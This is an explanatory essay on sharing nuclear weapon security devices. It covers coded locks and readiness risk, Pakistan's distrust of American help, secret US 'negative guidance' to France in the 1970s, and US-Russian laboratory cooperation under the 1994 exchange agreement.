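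Nobody knows the real inputs. The record of no accidental or unauthorized detonations is weak evidence about the risks, because an arsenal with a yearly risk of 1 in 17,000 would probably go thousands of years without one. Near misses add a little evidence. According to Frketic and colleagues, an air crash in North Carolina triggered five of the six devices that had to operate before a bomb could detonate, but that does not show how often the sixth would have been triggered too. The value of a lock depends on how its owner handles the code. States keep their time on alert secret, though satellites may reveal part of it. The most important unknown is how much longer a state would stay on alert because it had locks, and its own leaders may not know that until a crisis comes.

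Help with storage carries less readiness risk. Better vaults and guards make it safer to keep weapons off alert, so they give commanders no new reason to assemble them. But in this example, even perfect storage would remove only about a sixth of the total risk. A helper may have to choose between storage help, which is unlikely to backfire, and other help that could reduce the risk more but could also backfire.

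The same invented arsenal also allows a rough estimate of endorsement risk. The lock reduces the yearly risk by 0.00004 if habits stay the same. Suppose one more nuclear state would add a 0.001 yearly chance of a nuclear detonation from all causes, including deliberate war. The help would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a state appearing by more than 4 percentage points. Even weak encouragement to other states could outweigh the benefit of a good lock, although nobody has measured how much the help encourages them.

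### Whether refusal does any better

One reply to the readiness argument is that states assemble their weapons in a crisis anyway. If the state in the example spent half of a bad year on alert, its risk would be about 0.0005 without locks and 0.0001 with them. American history gives this reply some support, because the United States gave up its safest arrangement before it had locks. Its designers began sealing cores inside bombs in the mid-1950s, years before Kennedy ordered the first coded locks. However, a crisis lasts for weeks, and locks could encourage a state to keep assembled weapons near a border for decades.

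The reply to the endorsement argument is that refusing help has not led any state to give up its nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its half-dozen bombs around 1990 for its own reasons, not because anyone had refused to help secure them. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up weapons they could not simply use, and received help in return. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have kept theirs. A government can hardly expect to disarm one of these four by refusing to help it, so the case for refusing depends on how it affects other states.

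Frketic and colleagues hoped that help would give the United States leverage to roll back a new arsenal later. The post-Soviet cases are weak evidence for that, because the three governments received money and security assurances in exchange and had never built the weapons themselves. A state that has paid to develop its own weapons and believes it needs them would probably accept help securing them but still keep them.

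A helper can avoid much of the risk of seeming to endorse a new nuclear state by publishing general advice for all nuclear states at once, as the Pentagon did with its magazine article in 1961. But this works only for ideas simple enough to publish, and a state that uses them to build its own lock may still keep its weapons on alert for longer than it would without one.

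## Distrust of the helper: Pakistan and American locks

American lawyers refused to let Pakistan have coded locks, but Pakistan would probably not have accepted them anyway. The fourth premise of the shared-danger argument is that the recipient will accept the help and use it. This was true enough in Russia while the help was free and stayed outside the warhead. Pakistan was also short of money and had militants on its own soil, but its officers did not want any American device inside their warheads because they counted the United States among the countries that might try to take the weapons away.

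They had three fears. The first was espionage, because a helper would learn where the weapons were by installing fences and how they worked by fitting locks. The second was that a device the helper supplied might contain a hidden means of disabling the weapons, often called a "kill switch". The third was that Pakistanis might come to believe that foreigners controlled the arsenal, which would hurt the government politically even if the belief was false.

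### From the tests to Powell's offer

In May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices and Pakistan answered with six. The army then put General Khalid Kidwai in charge of protecting the new weapons. Sanger (2009) reports in *Nuclear-armed Jihadis*, an article based partly on an interview with Kidwai, that Pakistan's leaders feared a few weapons without a security system would invite foreign pressure to give them up. They decided to build a large arsenal quickly and hide it underground, where neither India nor the United States could seize or destroy it. They also had to convince the world that they could keep it safe. Kidwai therefore needed to learn nuclear security from the Americans without revealing how to neutralize the arsenal.

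In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government. The army already had custody of the weapons, so the coup did not change who guarded them, but it showed that Pakistani officers were prepared to act against their own government. Lewis recalls that a friend wrote an article that year calling for the United States to declassify basic information about PALs. That would have suited Pakistan, which could have used the information to design its own locks without fearing a hidden American kill switch.

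Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, for its first 15 years, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Conversation with Gen. Khalid Kidwai* (2015). Pakistan was open to advice from early on. In 2000 a "Liaison Committee" of senior American and Pakistani scientists met to help Pakistan create secure command codes, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. The codes were meant to stop unauthorized users, including plotters within the Pakistani military.

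Securing Pakistan's weapons became urgent after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials feared that the Taliban would seek those weapons once the United States invaded Afghanistan. They also learned that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan that August. Mahmood had worked on Pakistan's centrifuges and its plutonium reactor, and had told associates that the bomb belonged to the whole Muslim community. His views had alarmed his colleagues, and he had been pushed into early retirement in 1999.

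George Tenet, the head of the CIA, later called the reports of the meeting "frustratingly vague". Some described a discussion of a simple firing mechanism. Kidwai told Sanger that "nothing went anywhere". Pakistan never prosecuted the two men, because a trial might have exposed its secrets. Locks on warheads could not have prevented the meeting, because Mahmood had only his knowledge to offer.

Secretary of State Colin Powell offered Musharraf help with nuclear security that autumn. According to Feroz Khan's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, the Strategic Plans Division examined the offer and accepted training but declined technology, which it thought intrusive or likely to compromise secrecy. Khan is a retired brigadier and the division's former director of arms control, so he knew its thinking well but was hardly neutral about it.

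### A secret programme and its disclosure

Over the next six years the Bush administration spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. David Sanger and William Broad revealed the programme in *The New York Times* on 18 November 2007, and the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007) reprinted their article. The American energy and state departments had modelled the programme on their work in Russia. Much of the money went on fences, surveillance systems and equipment to track nuclear material that left a secure area.

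Pakistan also received helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. Pakistani staff trained in the United States, and American money was paying for a training centre in Pakistan that was supposed to open in 2007 but was far from finished. The whole effort cost less than $17 million a year, making it about a fifteenth the size of the Nunn-Lugar programme in Russia.

None of the reported equipment was meant to go inside a warhead, and it included no PALs or environmental sensing devices (ESDs). The help was therefore better suited to stopping thieves and smugglers than to stopping an officer who already had a nuclear weapon.

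The Times had known about the programme for more than three years but had held the story back at the request of the administration, which argued that disclosure could hurt the effort to secure the weapons. By November 2007 the Pakistani press had discussed parts of the programme, Kidwai had acknowledged "international" help, and Musharraf was struggling to stay in power. The newspaper reopened its inquiry, and the White House withdrew its request. The Columbia Journalism Review (2007) asked why readers had to wait.

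While the American help was secret, Musharraf did not have to defend it at home. Hersh (2009), an American investigative reporter, found that many Pakistanis took great pride in their arsenal and believed the United States really wanted to diminish or destroy it. When The Times asked Musharraf about American equipment and training in an interview two years before the disclosure, he replied, "Frankly, I really don't know the details." He added that Pakistan allowed no foreign intrusion in its facilities. He probably knew more than he admitted, and Pakistanis' distrust of the United States gave him a reason not to say so.

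Pakistan's Foreign Office replied to the article the next day. Its spokesman, quoted in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), described the cooperation as "rudimentary training and ideas". He said the tracing equipment was basic and meant to stop smugglers at ports and other exits, and that Pakistan had always had clear "red lines" to protect its own control procedures.

A Pakistani spokesman had good reason to play down the help, but Feroz Khan's claim that Pakistan accepted training and declined technology is also hard to reconcile with a list that includes helicopters and surveillance systems. Khan may have meant only technology close to the weapons, since he mentions that the US Department of Energy helped set up border screening. Neither he nor the American officials suggest that Pakistan received a lock.

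### Why Pakistan got no American lock

The American legal ruling against helping Pakistan's weapons programme covered even protective gear. The Bush administration then sent such gear, so the law cannot fully explain why it withheld PALs. According to Sanger and Broad, some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from a PAL. The government's nuclear experts who favoured sharing considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorist groups.

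Feroz Khan adds readiness risk to the arguments against transfer. The risk was serious in Pakistan, which he says keeps its warheads separate from their missiles and aircraft in peacetime.

Khan's main objection on the Pakistani side is that the transfer would have required the recipient to share details of its warhead design. "No country shares such secrets," he writes. Pakistan wanted only the concept, which Moscow had received in the 1960s.

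### Why a kill switch is hard to rule out

Sanger writes that the Pakistanis would "undoubtedly" have been right to suspect a kill switch in an American lock. He offers no evidence for this, and installing one would have been a considerable risk for the United States. If Pakistani engineers had found it, no other country would have trusted an American lock again.

But Pakistan could not have relied on that argument. A PAL disables the weapon after too many wrong codes, in some versions with a small explosion that wrecks the warhead. A hidden switch would just need another way to trigger the same mechanism. Even if a radio signal could not reach a warhead in a bunker, a saboteur could design the lock to fail after a certain date or to shut down when given a secret code.

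Inspection would give Pakistan only limited assurance. Suppose the United States had delivered fifty locks, five of them with a hidden switch, and Pakistan had taken apart ten chosen at random. Even if its engineers could recognize every hidden switch, the chance of finding no bad lock among the ten would be about 31 per cent. Taking apart all fifty would leave Pakistan with no locks to use and would teach its engineers a good deal about how American locks work, which some American officials were trying to prevent.

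An American promise that the locks contained no hidden switch would not have settled the matter either, because a government that had hidden one would promise the same thing. Training is much safer for the recipient, because a Pakistani officer who learns the two-person rule in New Mexico can judge for himself whether it makes sense, and the United States cannot disable the rule later.

States that intend to keep their weapons have more reason to fear sabotage by a helper. According to NTI's *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were more open to American help than Russia was because they welcomed the goal of complete denuclearization. A kill switch would hardly matter to a government that was giving its weapons up. Pakistan, like Russia, intended to keep its weapons, but its arsenal was much smaller, so losing a few warheads to sabotage would have weakened it more.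 China had similar suspicions of American technology.

### What Pakistan built for itself

Kidwai told Sanger that his engineers had developed their own coded locks, which Sanger calls "Pak-PALs", and that these were just as safe as the American ones. Nobody would tell Sanger whether the United States had helped with the design. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, says the Bush administration shared technical measures against unauthorized or accidental use. This and the 2000 meetings on command codes suggest that Pakistan received some advice about use control, but they do not show that Americans helped design the locks.

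The rest of the system, as Feroz Khan describes it, includes the two-person rule and, in some cases, a three-person rule. Material moves in special vehicles and containers designed to resist theft and tampering. Inspectors make both regular and surprise visits to compare the amount of nuclear material produced with the amount wasted. Khan thinks Pakistan may have modelled this method on American laboratories. A separate civilian regulator finished a network of six mobile emergency laboratories in December 2008 to respond to smuggled material and "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

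Much of the effort went into watching employees, mainly because the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold Pakistani nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Security in the early programme was meant to keep foreign spies and saboteurs away from the scientists. According to Feroz Khan, managers had no authority to question what the scientists were doing, and A. Q. Khan took advantage of this.

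The Strategic Plans Division later began to monitor employees' bank accounts, foreign trips and contacts. Kidwai put the workforce at about 70,000, of whom some 2,000 had "critical knowledge". Even if the screening were 99 per cent accurate for those 2,000, it would be wrong about 20 of them.

Americans could check very little of this. Kidwai accepted the money and sent progress reports, but Pakistan turned away auditors who asked to see how it was spent. Pakistani officials often would not show where or how they used the equipment, because that could reveal where the country's weapons were or how much bomb fuel it was making. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official involved in the programme told Sanger and Broad.

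Two American intelligence assessments in November 2007 concluded that Pakistan's arsenal was safe under current conditions. But a participant in American crisis simulations told Sanger that American officials did not know exactly how many weapons Pakistan had. They were more worried about the laboratories, where staff could understate how much uranium they had enriched, or claim that some of it was still stuck in the pipes.

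Kidwai answered these doubts by reminding Sanger that in 2007 the US Air Force had lost track of several nuclear weapons for 36 hours. Ejaz Haider, a Pakistani journalist responding to Sanger's article, saw no reason to doubt the Pakistani locks and no need for Pakistan to tell the world how they worked. This is a fair defence of secrecy, but outsiders still have only Kidwai's word that the locks are any good. Even Feroz Khan concedes that other countries cannot measure how effective the Pakistani system is.

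Outsiders know little more in 2026. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Indian missiles struck the Nur Khan air base at Chaklala, the district where the Strategic Plans Division has its headquarters. The International Atomic Energy Agency later said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear site. That is reassuring about accidents, but it doesn't show whether Pakistan moved warheads during the fighting or how well it guarded them. The Bush administration had worried that militants would provoke a clash with India so that Pakistan would move its weapons and make them easier to seize.

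### American plans to seize the weapons

Pakistani officers had specific reasons for suspicion. In November 2001, Hersh alleged in The New Yorker that an undercover Pentagon unit had explored plans for disarming Pakistani weapons. By 2009, according to Sanger, someone in Washington was running a simulation every few months of what to do if terrorists infiltrated the nuclear programme or took a weapon. In these exercises, the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secret American commando units, loaded soldiers and nuclear teams onto aircraft.

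American commandos flew deep into Pakistan in May 2011, killed bin Laden and left with his body. Six months later, the journalists Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder published the fullest account of American plans to seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons, in The Atlantic and the National Journal. Hot Air's *Great news* (2011), a post on a partisan blog, quotes the central passage. Under the plans, American teams would disable as many weapons as they could, secure the nuclear material and leave before missiles struck the bunkers. The teams trained on the kinds of trigger mechanism that Pakistani weapons "are thought to use".

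Goldberg told NPR (2011) that the plans were for use if American planners thought Pakistan was in danger of losing control of its weapons, and that Washington otherwise preferred the weapons to stay safe in Pakistani hands. Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist whom Feroz Khan quotes, was not sure in 2009 that any such plans existed. He thought an attempt to carry one out would probably fail and end in "multiple mushroom clouds".

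Some of the reporting is doubtful. Hersh wrote in 2009 that the two governments were negotiating understandings under which American units would help protect the arsenal in a crisis. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Sy Hersh and Pakistan's Nukes* (2009), his sourcing on Pakistan was weak. The Pakistani government had already denied a similar Boston Globe story.

Even if only Goldberg and Ambinder's account is right, Pakistan was reasonable to refuse American locks and to hide its storage sites. Raiders need to know where the weapons are and how to disable them. Fitting a PAL would have required Pakistan to share details of its warhead design, and the American teams, which had only guesses about the design, could have used those details. Most of these reports appeared after Pakistan had declined Powell's offer, but they suggest that its caution in 2001 was justified.

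The plans were meant only for an emergency, but that was little comfort because the Americans would decide when one had begun. Kidwai asked how intelligence agencies that had been so wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003 could be certain that Pakistan's arsenal was at risk. A mistaken raid could leave Pakistan without its main deterrent against India.

But the same secrecy could help a thief. Mother Jones (2011) summarized a report by Goldberg and Ambinder that Pakistan preferred to move nuclear material through ordinary traffic in civilian-style vehicles with no noticeable defences. Such vehicles are hard to identify by satellite, but militants who learned the route from an employee could easily attack one. If the report is right, Pakistan had made its material less safe from terrorists in order to hide it from the United States. That added risk would have given American planners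 more reason to prepare a raid.

Pakistan had a weaker case for turning away the auditors, because it could have shown them the receipts and the equipment at ports and border posts without revealing where it kept its warheads.

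## Giving guidance without giving designs: American help to France

Pakistan's officers feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch. A helper can avoid this problem with negative guidance, which means commenting only on the recipient's own designs and supplying no device. The recipient builds everything itself, so it has no foreign parts to inspect, but it has to show its work to the helper. Pakistan would not reveal details of its warheads. France, an American ally that had tested its first bomb in 1960, was willing to share such details.

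### How much a "no" gives away

Suppose a company is designing a waterproof bicycle lamp. Its engineers cannot decide on the seal, which could be rubber or silicone, flat or round, and inside or outside the screw thread. That makes eight possible designs, and each takes a month to build and test. A friendly competitor already makes a lamp that stays dry, but will not show anyone its drawings. The engineers bring the competitor their own drawing of a flat rubber seal outside the thread and ask what is wrong with it.

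If the competitor says only that the design as a whole is wrong, seven designs remain and the engineers have saved one month. They learn much more by asking about one feature at a time. The competitor tells them that rubber is a mistake, which leaves the four silicone designs. It doesn't object to a flat seal, which leaves two. It says the seal is in the wrong place, which leaves one. These three answers have saved up to seven months of testing, and the competitor has probably revealed the design of its own seal without providing a drawing.

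*The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) compares the method to twenty questions. If each question splits the remaining possibilities in half, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one design out of about a million. Even a refusal to answer can help the engineers asking the questions, because they may guess that they were close to a secret. The competitor answering them also learns which problems the engineers have not solved, and it sees their drawings.

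### From opposition to safety talks

The United States refused to help the French nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy feared that helping France would eventually lead West Germany to want nuclear weapons too. Relations got worse in 1966, when France left NATO's military structure. President Nixon, who took office in 1969, secretly reversed the policy. Most of what outsiders know about his decision comes from American records that William Burr collected in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*.

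In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with French missiles. President Nixon met the French president, Georges Pompidou, two months later and decided to be "forthcoming". Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, disagreed and wrote "please don't" to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Smith thought helping could harm arms talks with Moscow and relations with West Germany.

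In 1970 an American review considered helping France with missiles, powerful computers and nuclear safety. Officials argued fiercely about the first two but less about safety. France had broken off talks on safety in the 1960s and raised the subject again in 1970. American officials were receptive, partly because they would learn more about the French arsenal from such talks. In March 1971 Nixon approved limited help in all three areas. Kissinger had told him this would be a "political gesture to Paris" that did not require a major change of policy towards other countries.

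The rules for the safety talks barred the Americans from sharing Restricted Data on weapon design, or Formerly Restricted Data, which includes information on the safety and storage of weapons. They could explain the principles of PALs, but not the details. John McNaughton had kept to much the same limit when he described the locks in public in 1962. According to the Wilson Center, however, one document suggests a loophole that would let some details through.

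The talks began in June 1972. After two conferences, the American team was impressed that French safety practices were on a par with its own, according to a summary of the *Memorandum from Ronald I Spiers to the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (Spiers 1973). This suggests that the talks could make French weapons only modestly safer.

In the declassified records, "negative guidance" refers to American help with choosing a trigger for French warheads. The same method would work for a lock, which is less sensitive.

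### Who knew about the help

In November 1971, before the safety talks started, officials described the plan to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters. Most of its members, apart from Senator Stuart Symington, were in favour, according to a summary of the *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger* (Eliot, 1971).

In August 1973 Kissinger met the French defence minister, Robert Galley, in California to discuss negative guidance on warheads. In the transcript, the Office of the Historian's *313. Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger says it would be better to operate "within limits that don't have to be submitted to Congress". His cover story, if the press noticed Galley's plane, was that it had been diverted and Galley had visited to pay his respects.

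Galley had to hide the help from his own engineers too. He planned to present American advice as conclusions from France's own tests, and he suggested telling people that the country had a good intelligence service.

Washington and Paris had agreed not to tell other countries about the safety talks, but the Americans kept the British generally informed without telling the French. The Americans had several reasons to keep the help secret from everyone else. Other allies might have asked for the same help, West Germany and the Soviet Union might have objected, and the United States had just ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais adds that secrecy protected France's claim to an independent deterrent.

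The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized France as a nuclear-armed state, so helping it carried less risk of seeming to endorse a nuclear weapons program than helping Pakistan would later. Secrecy reduced that risk further, but it also left very few people able to object when the help grew.

### From missile repairs to warhead triggers

The help grew in stages:

| Date | What the president authorized | Main limit |
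|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | Safety talks, more powerful computers, and advice to make existing missiles more reliable | No help with developing new missiles |
| March 1973 | Information on protecting missiles from nuclear effects and on Soviet missile defences; sale of small simulators | General technology, not designs |
| June 1975 | Help with underground tests and with missiles carrying several warheads; basic knowledge of how weapon materials behave | No Restricted Data; no help with aiming each warhead separately |

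Much of the early missile work was practical. John Foster, who ran the work for the Pentagon, told Galley that the two sides had dealt with corroding gas tanks and with gyroscopes that drifted and could force a submarine to surface. They had also dealt with the danger of a missile launching by accident inside its submarine, so some of the most useful safety work took place outside the safety talks.

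The French soon wanted more. Around the time Galley's predecessor, Michel Debré, visited the United States in July 1972, they asked about the next generation of missiles and about smaller warheads. State Department officials heard that Foster had promised more than he should have, and that Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had to limit the damage.

In August 1973 Galley told Kissinger that France had successfully tested two different triggers. He needed to know which to develop. Kissinger proposed a procedure "like a seminar", in which the French would describe their options and the Americans would say which were wrong or too complicated. A month later Galley described the choice as one between three approaches to the primary, the stage that sets off the rest of a thermonuclear warhead. He offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data in return for their "negative advice".

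In *316. Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973), Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that this was apparently the help that France needed most urgently and that would save the most time and money. Picking one of three approaches takes only a few words, but it could spare France years of work on the other two. Galley hoped that American help as a whole would let France have weapons in 1978 or 1979 that it would otherwise not have had until 1984.

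It is not certain whether the Americans ever gave this advice. James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, read Galley the passage of the Atomic Energy Act that restricts the sharing of weapons data. He thought that negative guidance was probably legal but "a delicate matter". By the end of 1974 the subject was dormant. In August 1975 the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told Kissinger and President Ford, "if you could tell more to our people negatively, it would help". That October Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a senior State Department official, was still telling the French that the law was an obstacle.

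The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the whole programme in 1989 in a *Foreign Policy* article, "The Covert French Connection". He drew on interviews with more than 100 former officials and reported that the United States had provided negative guidance on warheads. He thought the cooperation was probably most intense under President Carter, who took office in 1977. Burr finds it unclear when the guidance became available, and French law keeps the French records closed. Ullman is probably right that the United States gave the guidance, since he had many sources and the declassified records confirm much of the rest of his account. But the released documents only show officials discussing the method, not using it on a trigger.

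### Whether a safety channel can stay about safety

At first the talks stayed on safety. Early in 1973 Melvin Laird reported no substantial problems in staying within the rules (*304. Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*). In April 1974 the talks were still mostly about safety.

The safety talks between the United States and France expanded to include underground testing. France was still exploding its test devices in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout. American officials suggested discussing underground tests at the third safety meeting, and in June 1975 President Ford formally added the subject to the safety programme. Kissinger wrote in *330. National Security Decision Memorandum 299* that this was meant to make underground tests safer and to encourage France to stop testing in the atmosphere.

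Both were good reasons. But the order also allowed the Americans to share technology for containing and measuring the explosions. Containment keeps radioactive material underground, which is a safety measure. Measurements of how a device performed can also help designers improve the next warhead. Ford did rule that the United States would not test French devices, although Kissinger had offered France the use of American underground test facilities in 1973.

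The biggest steps towards helping France with warheads came outside the safety talks, and presidents or their closest advisers took most of them deliberately. Nixon wanted a stronger French force, so he had little reason to see the expansion beyond safety as a failure. The French case is therefore weak evidence that safety talks turn into weapons help on their own, and better evidence that a government that wants to give more help can label much of that help "safety".

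Ford tried to keep control of the separate missile programme by requiring the White House to approve every agenda in advance and receive a record of every meeting. The rule was sensible but could not cover informal conversations, and some of Ullman's interviewees had "no confidence that anyone really knew" what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch and dinner. Negative guidance is particularly hard to police because a raised eyebrow may be enough to convey it and leaves no record.

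### What the Americans wanted in return

Making French weapons safer was probably the least important American motive. French safety practice was already good, and Kissinger valued the talks mainly as a gesture.

The United States also wanted France to cooperate more with NATO. American forces had to leave France when it left the alliance's military structure. Washington wanted compensation for the cost of moving them and a supply route across France to its troops in Germany. Laird advised against an explicit trade but thought any further missile help should depend on continued French movement on such issues. He reported progress on compensation, but France still refused to promise access to the supply route in wartime.

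Kissinger wanted bargaining power as well. He told colleagues he hoped to make Galley "drool" for American help while giving him nothing for some time. He also thought he could use the rivalry between France and Britain to keep Western Europe from uniting against the United States.

This did not work very well. France had received American missile help for more than two years when war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, yet Kissinger complained that the Europeans had behaved "not as friends but as hostile powers". The Americans let the new requests stall, including the one for negative guidance, but continued the existing missile help and the safety talks. Withholding safety advice would have given them little leverage, since France wanted that advice much less than help with triggers. It might also have left French weapons more dangerous to everyone, including Americans.

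### What Britain could get by asking

Under an agreement signed in 1958, Britain and the United States can exchange secret information about the design of nuclear weapons, so Britain did not have to rely on yes-or-no questions. Britain also bought American missiles for its submarines. The two governments could also discuss trading warhead materials. *Nixon. NSSM. Box H-182* (2021), a catalogue entry for files from the Nixon administration, mentions a British offer of plutonium in exchange for tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful.

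The United States gave France more limited help than it gave Britain, partly for legal reasons. The Atomic Energy Act required a country receiving help to contribute substantially to mutual defence. Britain clearly did, but it was harder to argue that France did after it left NATO's military structure. French scientists could therefore ask only whether they were doing something wrong, whereas British scientists could ask how to do it.

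Galley told Schlesinger that France could have bought American missiles, as Britain did, but preferred to manufacture everything itself. Tertrais, in WMD Junction, judges that France remained more independent than Britain in its technology, industry and operations. Negative guidance suited this policy of independence because France could take American advice and still truthfully say that it had built its own bomb.

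In 1985 the United States and France amended a 1961 agreement to give their cooperation a firmer legal basis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the amendment allowed them to exchange some classified information on the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities. After Ullman's article appeared, the American government insisted that all its cooperation with France had been legal. Tertrais thinks the cooperation may have violated the spirit of American law, and at times the letter.

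### Where negative guidance stops working

This kind of guidance works only if the recipient can already design the device. France could ask about triggers because its scientists had invented several and tested two. A new nuclear state that has never designed a coded lock may have no design to show, and telling it that its ideas are wrong would not give it a better one. It needs at least the general concept, which American officials published in the 1960s so that Moscow could learn from it.

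The recipient also has to trust the helper's answers. A dishonest helper could reject the best of three designs and lead the recipient to work for years on a worse one. France could check American advice with its own tests, and Galley called his offer to share data a sign of great trust in Foster. A rival would have more reason to suspect a trick and more to lose by showing its drawings. American scientists later gave similar hints to Russian colleagues, but by then the two sides had begun working together in person.

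## Trust between weapons laboratories: China and Russia compared

French scientists could learn a lot from Americans telling them "no" because they had already designed and tested triggers of their own. Engineers who have never built a device need much longer conversations. In his 2024 study of shared nuclear protection, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that nuclear states can share the most advanced safety and security devices only if their engineers meet regularly. Much of his evidence comes from comparing Russia and China. American weapons laboratories worked with both in the 1990s, but cooperated much more extensively with the Russians.

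### Why a complex device needs engineers who know each other

The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs in the early 1960s, when the two countries came close to war. Thirty years later it refused to share them with China, a trading partner. How friendly the countries were does not explain this well, so Ding looks at the devices. An official could describe the PALs of 1962 in a speech, but not those of the 1990s.

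Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down. A beginner can follow a bread recipe and still fail, because the recipe doesn't convey how the dough should feel. An engineer may know from years of failed tests which connector works loose on a rough road, but never have put it in a manual. The rest is secrecy. A lock inside a warhead has to interrupt the signals that arm the warhead, so two engineers who discuss the lock are soon discussing the warhead itself. Each has to judge what he may say and whether the other is trying to learn secrets, which is easier for people who have had such conversations before.

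Ding therefore treats regular contact as necessary for sharing complex devices but not sufficient, since governments may still forbid engineers who meet often from sharing anything. A single clear case of near-strangers sharing a complex device would refute his claim.

He drew on archives and 20 interviews to study four cases: American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. Using the same helper throughout rules out some rival explanations, such as one country's laboratories being more secretive than another's, though the findings might not hold for a different helper. His argument fits in a two-by-two table:

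| | Little contact between engineers | Regular contact between engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Sharing is possible (the idea of PALs, Soviet Union, 1961–1963) | Sharing is possible, but does not need the contact |
| **Complex device** | No sharing (American PALs, China and Pakistan) | Sharing is possible (warhead safety and security work, Russia, from 1994) |

Pakistan does not fit neatly into the table. It would not let Americans near its warheads and wanted only the concept of a lock, and sharing a concept belongs in the top row.

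### Russia: from a nuclear test to a formal agreement

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site, in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how to check the limit. One method used in the experiment relied on a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the wave showed how powerful the explosion was.

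A measurement cable close to a bomb also picks up the electromagnetic pulse, which can reveal secrets about the device. Soviet scientists struggled to explain this worry without disclosing what they wanted to hide. The two sides eventually agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need. Evgeny Avrorin of Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two weapons laboratories, recalled the episode in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a collection of participants' memories. He considered a certain level of trust the most important result. His colleague Rodion Voznyuk thought at the time that the experiment was a one-off and would become less important.

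The trust between the laboratories might have faded if the Soviet Union had survived. In December 1992 Russian specialists visited Los Alamos to discuss a storage facility for nuclear material. On the sidelines, they asked to talk about taking warheads apart. Radi Ilkaev of Arzamas-16, the other Russian laboratory, said that cooperation on something so sensitive would need careful management. Paul White, their contact at Los Alamos, agreed to take the proposal to Washington.

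The American laboratories started before they had an answer. Roger Hagengruber, a vice president of Sandia, set aside $1 million from Sandia's weapons programme for work with the Russians, and the laboratory spent at least 80 per cent of it in Russia. The State Department allowed joint seminars. According to David Nokes, who ran the effort, only a few people in Washington were willing to approve the work, though nobody was willing to forbid it.

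In July 1993 six Americans met about thirty Russians in Yekaterinburg. Symposia and workshops on accident-resistant containers, hazardous materials and explosives followed. By the end of September the laboratories had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in all. The money could not buy much equipment, but it brought several hundred Russian specialists into contact with Americans. Voznyuk says the meetings also let Russian security officers see that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

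Formal negotiations on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) began in February 1994 and needed only three short rounds. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, signed the agreement on 16 December 1994, and it took effect the following June. Each of its three working groups paired an American laboratory with a Russian one:

- Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 worked on safety during dismantlement.
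- Sandia and VNIIA, a weapons institute in Moscow, worked on protecting warheads from the outside, in storage and transport.
- Livermore and Chelyabinsk-70 worked on emergency response and on handling sensitive information.

Personal ties did not overcome every obstacle. The Russians believed that O'Leary had promised them modern high-speed computers, but American export rules forbade the transfer. A senior official in her department tried to get around the rules but failed, and the Russians resented this for years.

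### A solvent for explosives and an alarm for containers

The laboratories held their first formal workshop on dismantlement in June 2000, seven and a half years after the Russians had raised the subject at Los Alamos. High explosive that sticks to other warhead parts is dangerous to remove, and at the workshop specialists from Livermore described a solvent that dissolves it. The Russians said that the United States "has given us a gift".

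The largest joint project grew from the work of Sandia and VNIIA. The Russians had developed a system called AMIS, which monitors the condition of a warhead in its container. Sandia had a similar system called T-1. VNIIA tested a T-1 that Sandia had supplied, and Sandia tested a Russian AMIS. According to Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA, the tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same job.

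According to Ding, the engineers tested each other's components without exchanging computer code or performance data. They could do this by checking only how the equipment behaved from the outside. Suppose an American monitor should raise an alarm within ten seconds of someone lifting a container's lid. A Russian engineer could attach it to an empty container, lift the lid and time the alarm, then repeat the test in a freezer and on a lorry driving over a bad road. He would have to know how to connect the monitor and what its alarm means, but he would not need its program or Sandia's own test results, which might show the conditions under which it fails and so help someone defeat it.

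A sealed-box test does not rule out a hidden function. If the monitor also recorded where the lorry went, the stopwatch would not reveal it. Pakistan's officers worried that American locks might have hidden functions too. But a Russian commander who became suspicious of a monitor could remove it.

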